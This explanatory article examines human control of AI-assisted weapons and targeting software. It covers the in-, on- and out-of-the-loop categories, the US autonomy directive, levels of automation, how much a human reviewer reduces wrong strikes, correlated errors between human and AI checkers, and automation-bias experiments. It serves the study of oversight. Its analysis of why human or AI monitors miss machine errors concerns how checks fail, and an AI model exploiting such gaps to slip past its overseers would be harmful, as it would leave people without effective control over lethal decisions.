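# Human-machine teaming in weapons and military decision support

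## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "teaming" mean?

In the military, human-machine teaming means dividing the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets between people and machines. The machines may be weapons, such as drones that steer themselves into a target, or decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but does not fire. For decades, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and military staffs have used computers to help weigh their options since the 1970s. Better image recognition and cheap drones have since brought software into almost every step of an attack, and people now argue over which steps a human should still perform.

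Armed forces divide tasks between people and machines in several ways. A human in the loop approves each attack. A human on the loop supervises the machine and can stop it. A human out of the loop sets limits before launch and has no further say. In teaming, a person and a machine work on the task together, as partners. Officers, manufacturers and campaigners use these terms differently. How far anyone can rely on each arrangement depends on the sensors, radio links, software and human attention available.

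### One attack, four arrangements

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. Suppose that three enemy tanks have stopped at the edge of a wood, two hundred metres from a farmhouse, and that an army brigade has a surveillance drone overhead and an armed drone ready to launch. The attack then has five steps:

1. Find: the surveillance drone's camera picks up three warm shapes under the trees.
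2. Identify: a person or a program works out that the shapes are tanks, and enemy ones, rather than tractors or a friendly unit.
3. Decide: a person or a program settles whether to attack them, with what and when, given the farmhouse.
4. Strike: the armed drone flies out, picks up the tanks with its own camera and dives.
5. Assess: the surveillance drone looks again, to see whether the tanks are burning or merely covered in dust.

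With a human in the loop, software can find the shapes, label them as tanks and put them at the top of a list, but then it must stop. An officer looks at the picture, notices the farmhouse, and approves or refuses an attack on those three tanks. The officer only has to approve the choice of target, so after approval the drone may do the rest by itself, including terminal guidance, which is software that steers a weapon to its target over the last part of the flight.

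With a human on the loop, software takes the third step too. The officer's screen shows that the drone has selected the tanks and is about to attack, and the officer can call it off. If the officer is busy with another screen or can't decide, the attack goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it would have needed the officer's approval. Hunting tanks this way would be unusual, since armed forces mostly put people on the loop for defence against incoming missiles and rockets, where there may be no time to approve each shot.

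When a human is out of the loop, they make all their decisions before the drone finds anything. A commander might order it to search a square four kilometres on a side for forty minutes, attack any vehicle that its software classes as a tank, and return if it finds none. The commander chooses a place, a period and a type of target, but never sees these three tanks. If the farmhouse matters, the commander has to know about it in advance and draw the square to exclude it.

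In teaming, the person and the machine work together across several steps. The drone's software tracks every vehicle in view while the operator tries to work out what the vehicles are doing. The operator suspects that one of the three is a recovery vehicle towing a wreck and sends the drone round for a side view. The software changes its label based on the new picture, and the operator uses that label to decide where to look next. Somebody still has to hold the authority to release the weapon, so a team can work with the person in the loop or on it.

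### The loop words and the US categories

The loop terms reached a wide public through Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. It sorted robotic weapons by their level of human involvement, and presented this division as one that others already used. In-the-loop weapons "can select targets and deliver force only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons can do both without any human input.

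Two days after that report came out, in November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first public policy of any country on autonomy in weapons. It reissued the directive in January 2023, and a White House memorandum of 2026 has ordered a further review. The 2023 text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), contains three categories:

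- A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, after somebody has activated it, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements", even after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

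The 2012 version used "human" where the new one uses "operator". Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, judged in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the three definitions had not changed in substance, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The important verb is "select". In the directive, target selection means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Software may search for possible targets, track and identify them, alert the operator, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as a person chooses what to attack. Other kinds of autonomy don't count at all. Gregory Allen, writing in 2022 in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, gave the example of hypersonic missiles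 that use AI to optimise their flight. Under the directive this has no bearing on whether they are autonomous weapons. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

Much then depends on how large a "specific target group" can be. The 2012 directive did not define the term, which caused considerable confusion. The U.S. Department of Defense now limits it to a discrete group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes or types of target, such as a model of tank. So the officer who approves an attack on those three tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while the commander who sends a drone to attack any tank in the square is using an autonomous one. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new text.

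Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. An operator selected the formation, but the software would be deciding which tanks had belonged to it. The longer a weapon has to search, the less the operator's original choice determines what it hits.

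The directive's examples of semi-autonomous weapons include some homing missiles that switch on their seekers only after launch and lock on to what they find. The U.S. Department of Defense counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. The classification depends on how the crew uses the missile, because the same missile, fired carelessly, could lock on to a target that nobody had chosen.

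Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) set the two vocabularies side by side. With the person's part added, the match looks like this:

| Loop term | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Closest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves the target or target group | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop the attack | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous |
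| Out of the loop | Sets area, time and target type before launch | The attack goes ahead, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous (without supervision) |

These terms don't map exactly onto the definitions used by the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Human Rights Watch uses "fully autonomous weapon" for any out-of-the-loop weapon, and also for one whose nominal supervisor provides so little supervision that it effectively operates without one. The two could therefore classify the same weapon differently, even with the same operator and stop button, because they disagree about what the operator can actually do, and examining the hardware would not resolve that disagreement.

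The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Human Rights Watch described the 2012 text as containing such a "basic requirement". Allen, in a piece published by CSIS, wrote that neither the phrase nor the requirement appears anywhere in Defense Department policy. Allen had found the same mistake among senior officers. Colonel Marc Pelini, then responsible for requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point in the decision cycle. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, took a similar view of lethal force against people. Pelini's mistake could have had practical effects, because some of the defensive autonomy Pelini thought forbidden was exempt even from the directive's special approval process.

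The 2023 text has no such rule either. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it subjects many autonomous weapons to approval by senior officials. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by choosing where and when to send the weapon. The old text required a weapon to finish its engagements within a time consistent with the commander's intentions, and the revision tightened this by adding a geographic area. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or seek operator input. Scharre reads this as barring the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon with no limits in time and space. How much judgment is "appropriate" remains open. Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard, and the directive still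 doesn't specify how many weapons one operator may manage.

### Levels of automation

The loop words describe a single moment, the choice of a target. Engineers already had a finer scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulator arms under the sea, and out of that work came ten levels of automation that researchers still cite. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, worked with, the levels run roughly as follows:

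1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
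10. It decides and acts on everything, and disregards the person.

A weapon with a human in the loop is at level 5, and one with a human on the loop is at level 6. The computer may do the same work at both levels, and the only difference is that at level 5 it waits for the person's approval, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upwards, the person can no longer prevent the action, and the levels differ only in how much the person learns about it. Levels 2 to 4 describe decision support, where the computer advises and people act.

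A single number cannot describe a system that automates some functions much more than others. Suppose the brigade's software searches thousands of images for tanks without human help, then an officer picks a target from the results and a gun crew loads and fires by hand. The search belongs near the top of the scale, and the loading and firing near the bottom. The 2000 revision therefore rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These correspond fairly well to finding, identifying, deciding and striking, and assessment begins the cycle again with new information. The brigade's system then rates high on the first two functions, low on choosing and lowest on carrying out.

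Decision-support systems typically have this lopsided profile. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places them in the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making by the American colonel John Boyd. The software turns raw intelligence into a picture of the situation for the observe and orient phases, and it can generate and rank courses of action for the decide phase, but it leaves the acting to others. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media, and its image-recognition models detect and track vehicles and structures. Users can set rules that trigger an alert and ask the system questions in plain English, but none of these functions fires a weapon.

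There are sound reasons to automate so unevenly. Sensors now collect far more data than analysts can review, so the pressure to automate is strongest at the start of the chain. A mistake there can also, in principle, still be corrected, unlike a mistake in firing. But the sophistication of a weapon's software doesn't determine how much it may do without approval. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone, has the opposite profile. It does little more analysis than comparing radar emissions with a stored library, yet it can attack without anyone's approval.

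Uneven automation has drawbacks, though. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and that it can burden the operator with new demands for coordination. The officer in the example can approve or refuse only what the software has found and labelled. The officer may never get to consider a fourth vehicle that the software missed, or may judge a school bus as a truck because the software labelled it as one. "Human in the loop" accurately describes how such a system chooses its target, but not how much of the earlier work any person has checked.

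### What "teaming" adds

"Teaming" is the loosest of these terms. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by the British defence institute RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project, defines it as a process with a feedback loop between person and machine that changes the behaviour of both. The paper contrasts this with artillery, where the crew knows what the gun will do and the gun produces no information of its own that the crew must take into account. A drone that classifies targets does produce such information, which can change the operator's next order, and the operator's rules of engagement restrict what the drone may do. The paper reserves "collaboration" for mental tasks such as decision-making and "teaming" for tasks in physical space, but says that the most advanced uses involve both. It also distinguishes teaming from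 full autonomy, in which people do nothing after design and launch.

This definition is so broad that any operator whose drone has target recognition would be part of a team, whether in the loop or on it, so "teaming" cannot mark another position on the same scale. A narrower sense, human-machine pairing, is more useful. In pairing, a person and a machine work on one task, and each does the part it does better. Research on undersea vehicles in the late 1970s distinguished two ways a person and a computer can divide control. They can share it by working on the same task at the same time, or trade it, with one handing the task over completely and perhaps taking it back later. Most in-the-loop attacks consist of trades, in which the software searches, then the officer decides, then the drone flies. The operator and the software share control when the operator sends the drone round for a side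 view and reads the picture while the software relabels it.

Kaushal and colleagues base their case for teaming on comparative advantage. People generally do better where the relations between things matter, and machines do better with huge volumes of data or where a task needs speed, precision or endless repetition. They argue that a team that divides the work along those lines can outperform both the person and the machine, which researchers call complementarity. Their paper draws on three workshops, a literature review and consultations with experts. It makes a reasonable case for expecting complementarity, but experiments are needed to find out whether real teams achieve it.

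### The same drone in two arrangements

A drone's category, like a missile's, can depend on the firing procedure. The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700, drones that run on its Lattice software. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets on their own and coordinate with one another under a single human operator. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive reportedly said that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. The Altius is therefore at level 6 as marketed, but at level 5 as the chief executive described it. Different settings and standing orders could account for the whole difference.

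The only evidence on the Altius is a sales phrase and an executive's description, neither of which records what crews do in combat. Just Security itself cautions that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. But other systems support the general point that the arrangement can change while the equipment stays the same. Scharre notes that the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot air-defence system both have several modes with different degrees of autonomy. The 2023 directive accounts for this, so a semi-autonomous mode no longer exempts a weapon from review if the weapon also has an autonomous one, although certain defensive uses remain exempt.

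Nobody can therefore tell from a drone's specifications alone whether it is an autonomous weapon. One also has to know the mode, the orders and the habits of the crew. If the weapon can already strike without a person's approval, a government's assurance that a person approves every strike holds only while the order requiring approval remains in force.

### Three reasons to keep a person

If equipment can work with or without a person, an armed force needs a reason to keep the person. Scharre distinguishes three roles a person can fill in an engagement, and each gives such a reason.

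The person may be an essential operator, without whom the weapon cannot attack accurately and effectively. If the brigade's software confuses tanks with decoys or burnt-out hulls and the officer does not, the officer makes the weapon work better. This reason for involving a person weakens as software improves, and wherever events move so fast that the person becomes the slower and less accurate part of the system.

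As a moral agent, the person judges whether using force is right in the circumstances. More accurate recognition of tanks does not settle that question. Even if the three shapes are enemy tanks, the attack may be wrong because a family is sheltering in the farmhouse, or because the crews have climbed out and are trying to surrender.

The third role is the fail-safe, a person who can intervene when the weapon malfunctions or when the situation has changed since launch. This is valuable because a person is unlikely to fail in the same way and at the same moment as the software. To intervene, the person has to notice the problem, have time to act, and have a working link to the weapon.

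An officer in the loop can fill three roles: essential operator, moral judge and fail-safe. A supervisor on the loop is not needed to complete the attack and serves mainly as a fail-safe, who can exercise moral judgment only in the time allowed for a veto. If nobody can intervene after launch, all the moral judgment has to come before it, and there is no human fail-safe afterwards. A trial in which software identifies tanks more accurately than trained gunners would therefore be strong evidence against needing a human operator, but it would barely change the case for a human moral judge or fail-safe.

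## How much can a human check add to reliability?

Of these three roles, the fail-safe is the easiest to put into numbers. The argument for having a person approve each attack runs as follows:

1. Machines sometimes pick out the wrong object.
2. People do so too, but they tend to go wrong on different objects.
3. With a human in the loop, an attack needs the machine and the person to agree.
4. Fewer wrong attacks therefore happen than if the machine acted alone.

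Maven, the main US targeting software, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may do better.

In support of the second premise, Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that machines are brittle. An autonomous system follows its program exactly, even in situations its designers did not foresee, whereas a person can depart from instructions and use common sense. Image recognition offers some further support. According to *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), people typically make mistakes because of poor light or awkward angles, while models are more prone to errors such as taking two different people for the same person.

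The third premise is true by definition, and it means the human check can't directly add wrong attacks. The number of wrong attacks it removes depends on how much the human's errors actually differ from the machine's.

### Two chances to be wrong

The chance of attacking any given non-target is a product of two terms:

*chance of a wrong attack = chance that the machine nominates the object × chance that the person approves it, given that the machine nominated it*

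The second term is easy to get wrong. Suppose tests show that an officer, working without software, mistakes one non-target in ten for a target. Using 10% in the formula is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the objects that fool the software are no more likely than other non-targets to fool the officer. But when reviewing nominations, the only tractors and sheds the officer sees are those that looked enough like tanks to get through the software.

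Suppose the brigade's sensors pick up 4,000 objects, of which 200 are lawful targets. The software flags 90% of the targets and 5% of everything else, so it makes 180 correct nominations and 190 wrong ones. An alert reviewer and a credulous one both accept 95% of the correct nominations, but the alert reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong ones, while the credulous reviewer rejects only 20%.

| | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Share right |
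|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 180 | 190 | 49% |
| Alert reviewer | 171 | 38 | 82% |
| Credulous reviewer | 171 | 152 | 53% |

By the formula, the alert reviewer reduces the chance of attacking a non-target from 5% to 1% (5% × 20%), while the credulous one reduces it only to 4% (5% × 80%). Both units have a human in the loop, so someone who knew only that an officer had approved every attack could not tell which unit was more reliable.

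### Rare targets and refused targets

Software that wrongly flags only one non-target in twenty sounds accurate, yet more than half of its nominations are wrong. The reason is that the brigade's area holds nineteen non-targets for every target, so a small error rate on the larger group outweighs a high success rate on the smaller one. This is the base-rate effect, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls a trap for anyone who reads a low false-positive rate as a promise that flagged cases are real. With the same software and the same reviewers, the share of attacks that are right depends heavily on how common targets are:

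| Lawful targets among 4,000 objects | No reviewer | Credulous reviewer | Alert reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| 200 | 49% | 53% | 82% |
| 20 | 8% | 10% | 30% |

An army facing a tank division in open country may be near the top row, while one looking for a few rocket launchers in a city is near the bottom, where seven in ten attacks are wrong even with the alert reviewer. A test that reports only error rates, or that is run on a range full of tanks, is therefore a poor guide to how the same team would perform in the city.

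In the 200-target example, the reviewer also refuses nine real targets, and the software never flagged another 20. A reviewer could avoid every wrong attack by refusing everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the same point about checking in general, that without a limit or penalty on false alarms, a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything. If one of the nine refused targets is a missile launcher, the refusal endangers whoever the launcher fires at next.

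Review also takes time. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), volunteers used a decision tree to sort objects into hostile and non-hostile, taking 9 to 15 seconds per object. At that pace, one officer working without a break would need 55 to 93 minutes to review the brigade's 370 nominations. Even someone who followed the tree perfectly would have missed 13% of the hostile objects and wrongly labeled 4.6% of the others as hostile.

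### Errors with a common cause

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out what happens when errors are not independent. Their subject is one AI model checking another, but the algebra holds for any two judges. If the two have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on non-targets, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then the chance that both are wrong about the same object is

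$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With error rates of 5% and 10%, the software and the officer are both wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and this can reach 5% if the errors overlap completely. For the brigade, that is the difference between 19 wrong attacks and 190, though the software and the officer are each as accurate in one case as in the other.

People do seem to err differently from machines, though not independently. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), AI models and committees of three people did the same AI-safety judgement task. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and models, against 0.60 between two models. The task did not involve identifying tanks, so we can't assume the same figure applies here. But if it did, the formula would give about 121 wrong attacks, and the officer who is fooled by one non-target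 in ten when working alone would approve nearly two thirds of the software's mistakes. That officer would need a correlation of about 0.08 to do as well as the alert reviewer.

One reason an officer's errors can correlate with the software's is that both rely on the same sensor image. If a tractor under a tarpaulin appears as a warm blur a dozen pixels wide, the officer has no more information than the software. Similarly, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

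An outdated database can defeat several layers of review. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a military procurement headquarters some 300 metres away. Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that an intelligence officer had located the headquarters with a map-reading technique too rough for bombing. Nobody asked about the technique in three CIA meetings to review the target. Military reviewers then checked the coordinates against a database where an analyst had entered the same information, a process Tenet called "circular". The databases that should have shown an embassy nearby still listed it at its pre-1996 address, four miles away.

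One officer, who had come across the target by chance, remembered seeing information years earlier that put the headquarters a block away. The officer telephoned the task force in Naples to object three days before the strike, but the warning never reached anyone senior enough to stop the attack. The only person who caught the error was the one with a separate source of information.

The US strike of 28 February 2026 that hit a school in Minab, Iran, seems to have had a similar cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, put the deaths at more than 150 and reported that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Analysts had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but they recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, according to US press reports summarised in Ifeng's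 *Pentagon investigators: a series of US errors led to the attack on an Iranian primary school* (2026, in Chinese). Some staff had expected Maven to flag stale data, but its maker, Palantir, said this was not its responsibility. The Pentagon had not published its own report by mid-October (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026), so much of this account rests on what officials told journalists. Albergotti also argued that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have prevented the strike. If so, a machine could have supplied the separate evidence as well as a person could.

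Deception is harder to deal with, because an enemy can design it to fool both the person and the machine. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed real and AI-generated photographs to 136 members of the public and to four AI models, since superseded. Overall, people's and models' errors were largely uncorrelated, which looks promising for a combined check. But on fakes from the best image generator, people did no better than guessing, and the models caught only 6%. If decoy tanks were missed at the same rates, 94% would get past the software and about half of those would get past the reviewer, even with fully independent errors, so nearly half of all the decoys would be attacked.

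### Why a second reviewer may not help

How much a second officer would help depends on whether they can catch errors that the alert reviewer misses. If the second officer also rejected 80% of the wrong nominations, independently of the alert reviewer, the 38 wrong attacks would fall to about 8. But suppose the alert reviewer caught 152 wrong nominations because the images contained some clue, such as wheels where a tank has tracks, and passed 38 because the images contained none. A second officer looking at the same images would find no clue in those 38 either, so all 38 wrong attacks would remain. If that officer also refused another 5% of the real targets, right attacks would drop from 171 to 162, and the share of attacks that are right would fall slightly, from 82% to 81%. An officer with other information, such as an intercepted radio message or last week's photograph of the same field,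 might catch some of the 38.

Using another program as the extra reviewer has the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities increase.

Armed forces could test whether two checkers make errors independently, instead of assuming it, by comparing how often both are wrong on the same case with the product of their separate error rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did this for programs that detect AI-written text. Out of 1.77 million human-written pages, two detectors both wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. A similar test on AI-written text showed that errors were not independent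 between one of these detectors and a third from the same developer. The third detector missed 36% of the texts that the other had missed, but only 4% of those that the other had caught.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends recording human reviewers' judgements before showing them the machine's, and planting known faults to see how many the reviewers catch. Both methods require somebody to know the right answer, which is easy in training but may take an investigation on the ground after a real strike.

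### When the check does harm

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that having a human in the loop sometimes works less well than having none, and Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that oversight corrects fewer errors in a crisis, when people have to decide quickly on incomplete information. Review prevents some wrong attacks but also blocks some right ones. If both kinds of error count equally, removing the check lowers total error whenever the reviewer refuses more real targets than wrong ones. In the example, the alert reviewer stops 152 wrong attacks and refuses nine real targets, and even the credulous reviewer stops 38 wrong attacks, so on these numbers both are worth keeping.

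Better software changes the result. If it flags only one non-target in a thousand, there are about four wrong nominations. The alert reviewer then stops three of them and still refuses nine real targets, so removing the check lowers the number of errors. Few people would count the two kinds equally, however. The general condition for keeping the check is

*wrong attacks prevented × harm of each > real targets refused × harm of each*

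With the better software, the alert reviewer is worth keeping only if a wrong attack is at least three times as bad as a missed target, and the credulous reviewer only if it is about twelve times as bad. Someone thinking of the farmhouse may consider a wrong attack far more than twelve times as bad. A ship's captain with a missile ten seconds away may not, because missing that target can mean losing the ship.

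A check can also increase wrong attacks indirectly. Suppose a commander, reassured that an officer looks at everything, runs the software on a loose setting that flags 5% of non-targets, when a strict setting would flag 1%. The strict setting with no reviewer would produce 38 wrong attacks, while the loose setting with the credulous reviewer would produce 152. The strict setting would probably miss more real targets, however. This is one way human control can become what War on the Rocks calls an illusion that distracts from other solutions. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, similarly concluded from recent battlefields that human control over the trigger pull alone will not protect civilians adequately.

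A person can check some of the software's decisions rather than all or none. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a scheme with two confidence thresholds. Software decides the cases above the upper threshold and below the lower one, and a person decides those in between. A force that requires human approval for every attack can use only the lower threshold, letting software discard unlikely targets but not strike likely ones. The scheme assumes that when the software reports 95% confidence, it is right 95% of the time. A good decoy breaks that assumption because the software gives it a high score.

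All these calculations use average error rates, which don't show whether many errors could happen together. Scharre concedes that people make mistakes and commit atrocities, but points out that every weapon of one type may share a flaw, so large numbers could fail at once. He adds that a single autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong things until it ran out of ammunition. An officer who approves attacks one by one can refuse the first absurd target and take the system out of service. Defense One (2015) compared such people to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices plunge. A reviewer who seems to do more harm than good on an average day could still be worth keeping to stop the system if an update goes wrong.

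*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, makes a similar case to Congress for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. But it says that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is strongest in the conditions where the fragility of AI models is most dangerous. If that is right, reviewers will reject the smallest share of wrong nominations when the software produces the most of them.

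## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

In experiments where researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice, people followed anywhere from under a tenth to about two thirds of it. The share depends largely on who the people are, how well they can do the task alone, and how reliable the machine has seemed so far.

Automation bias comes in two forms. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the brigade's software fails to detect a fourth tank that is visible on the video, and the officer never looks for one. In a commission error, a person follows the machine even though other evidence contradicts it, as when the software labels a tractor as a tank and the officer approves the attack despite its visible wheels. An officer in the loop who reviews nominations mainly risks commission errors. A supervisor on the loop also risks omission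 errors, because there may be no alarm to signal a problem.

### Inattention, distrust and invisible errors

Loss of vigilance over time can look much like automation bias from outside. During the Second World War, well-trained, motivated British airborne radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips on their screens as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test of 1948, volunteers watched a hand move round a dial in steps and had to report an occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. The volunteers had no machine to rely on, so this loss of vigilance is a separate problem from automation bias. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review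 of 75 years of this research, reports that a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect.

People can also distrust a machine that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

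People can accept a machine's wrong advice or reject its right advice, so how often they agree with it is a poor measure of how well they check it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

Some errors are invisible to any reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for catching an error: the error must be detectable, the overseer must be capable of recognising it, and there must be an effective way to intervene. The officers who reviewed the Belgrade target could not detect the error because the database they checked it against contained the same mistake. A fair test of automation bias therefore has to give people evidence that would expose the error if they looked.

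### Students, pilots and radiologists

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a test of whether people catch an automated aid's mistakes. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students spent a little over an hour on a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

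Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Both groups did the same task for the same time, so tiredness or boredom alone can't explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid.

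The students did what the aid told them even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a study in which professional pilots used to electronic cockpits flew simulated flights with similar traps. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Those who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming cues that had never appeared. If officers do the same, an honest statement after a strike that the picture matched the software's label is weak evidence that anyone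 checked.

Radiologists have done worse than the students on one measure. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

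### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Identifying aircraft is closer to what the brigade's officer does. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They wanted broader evidence because earlier work, including a 2004 paper by Mary Cummings on time-critical decision aids, had often dealt with pilots, older kinds of automation or narrow samples. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer.

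People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after its advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge breeds overconfidence. They suggest that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know nothing are wary of it and those who know a lot are more discriminating.

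These percentages combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so they measure reliance rather than error. Most participants also found the task very hard. In five practice rounds without advice, they got an average of 2.65 right, when flipping a coin would have averaged 2.5. Somebody who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so it seems harsh to call that a bias. Skill also mattered, as people who got every practice aircraft right later switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

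Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked separately at the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong and the picture had enough detail to prove it. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, they estimated that cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

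That is encouraging, and the paper suggests that military education may be the reason, though it can't prove this. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots were common. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this, but probably not all. The cadets were no more willing to accept correct advice, although the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

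### Soldiers deciding whether to strike

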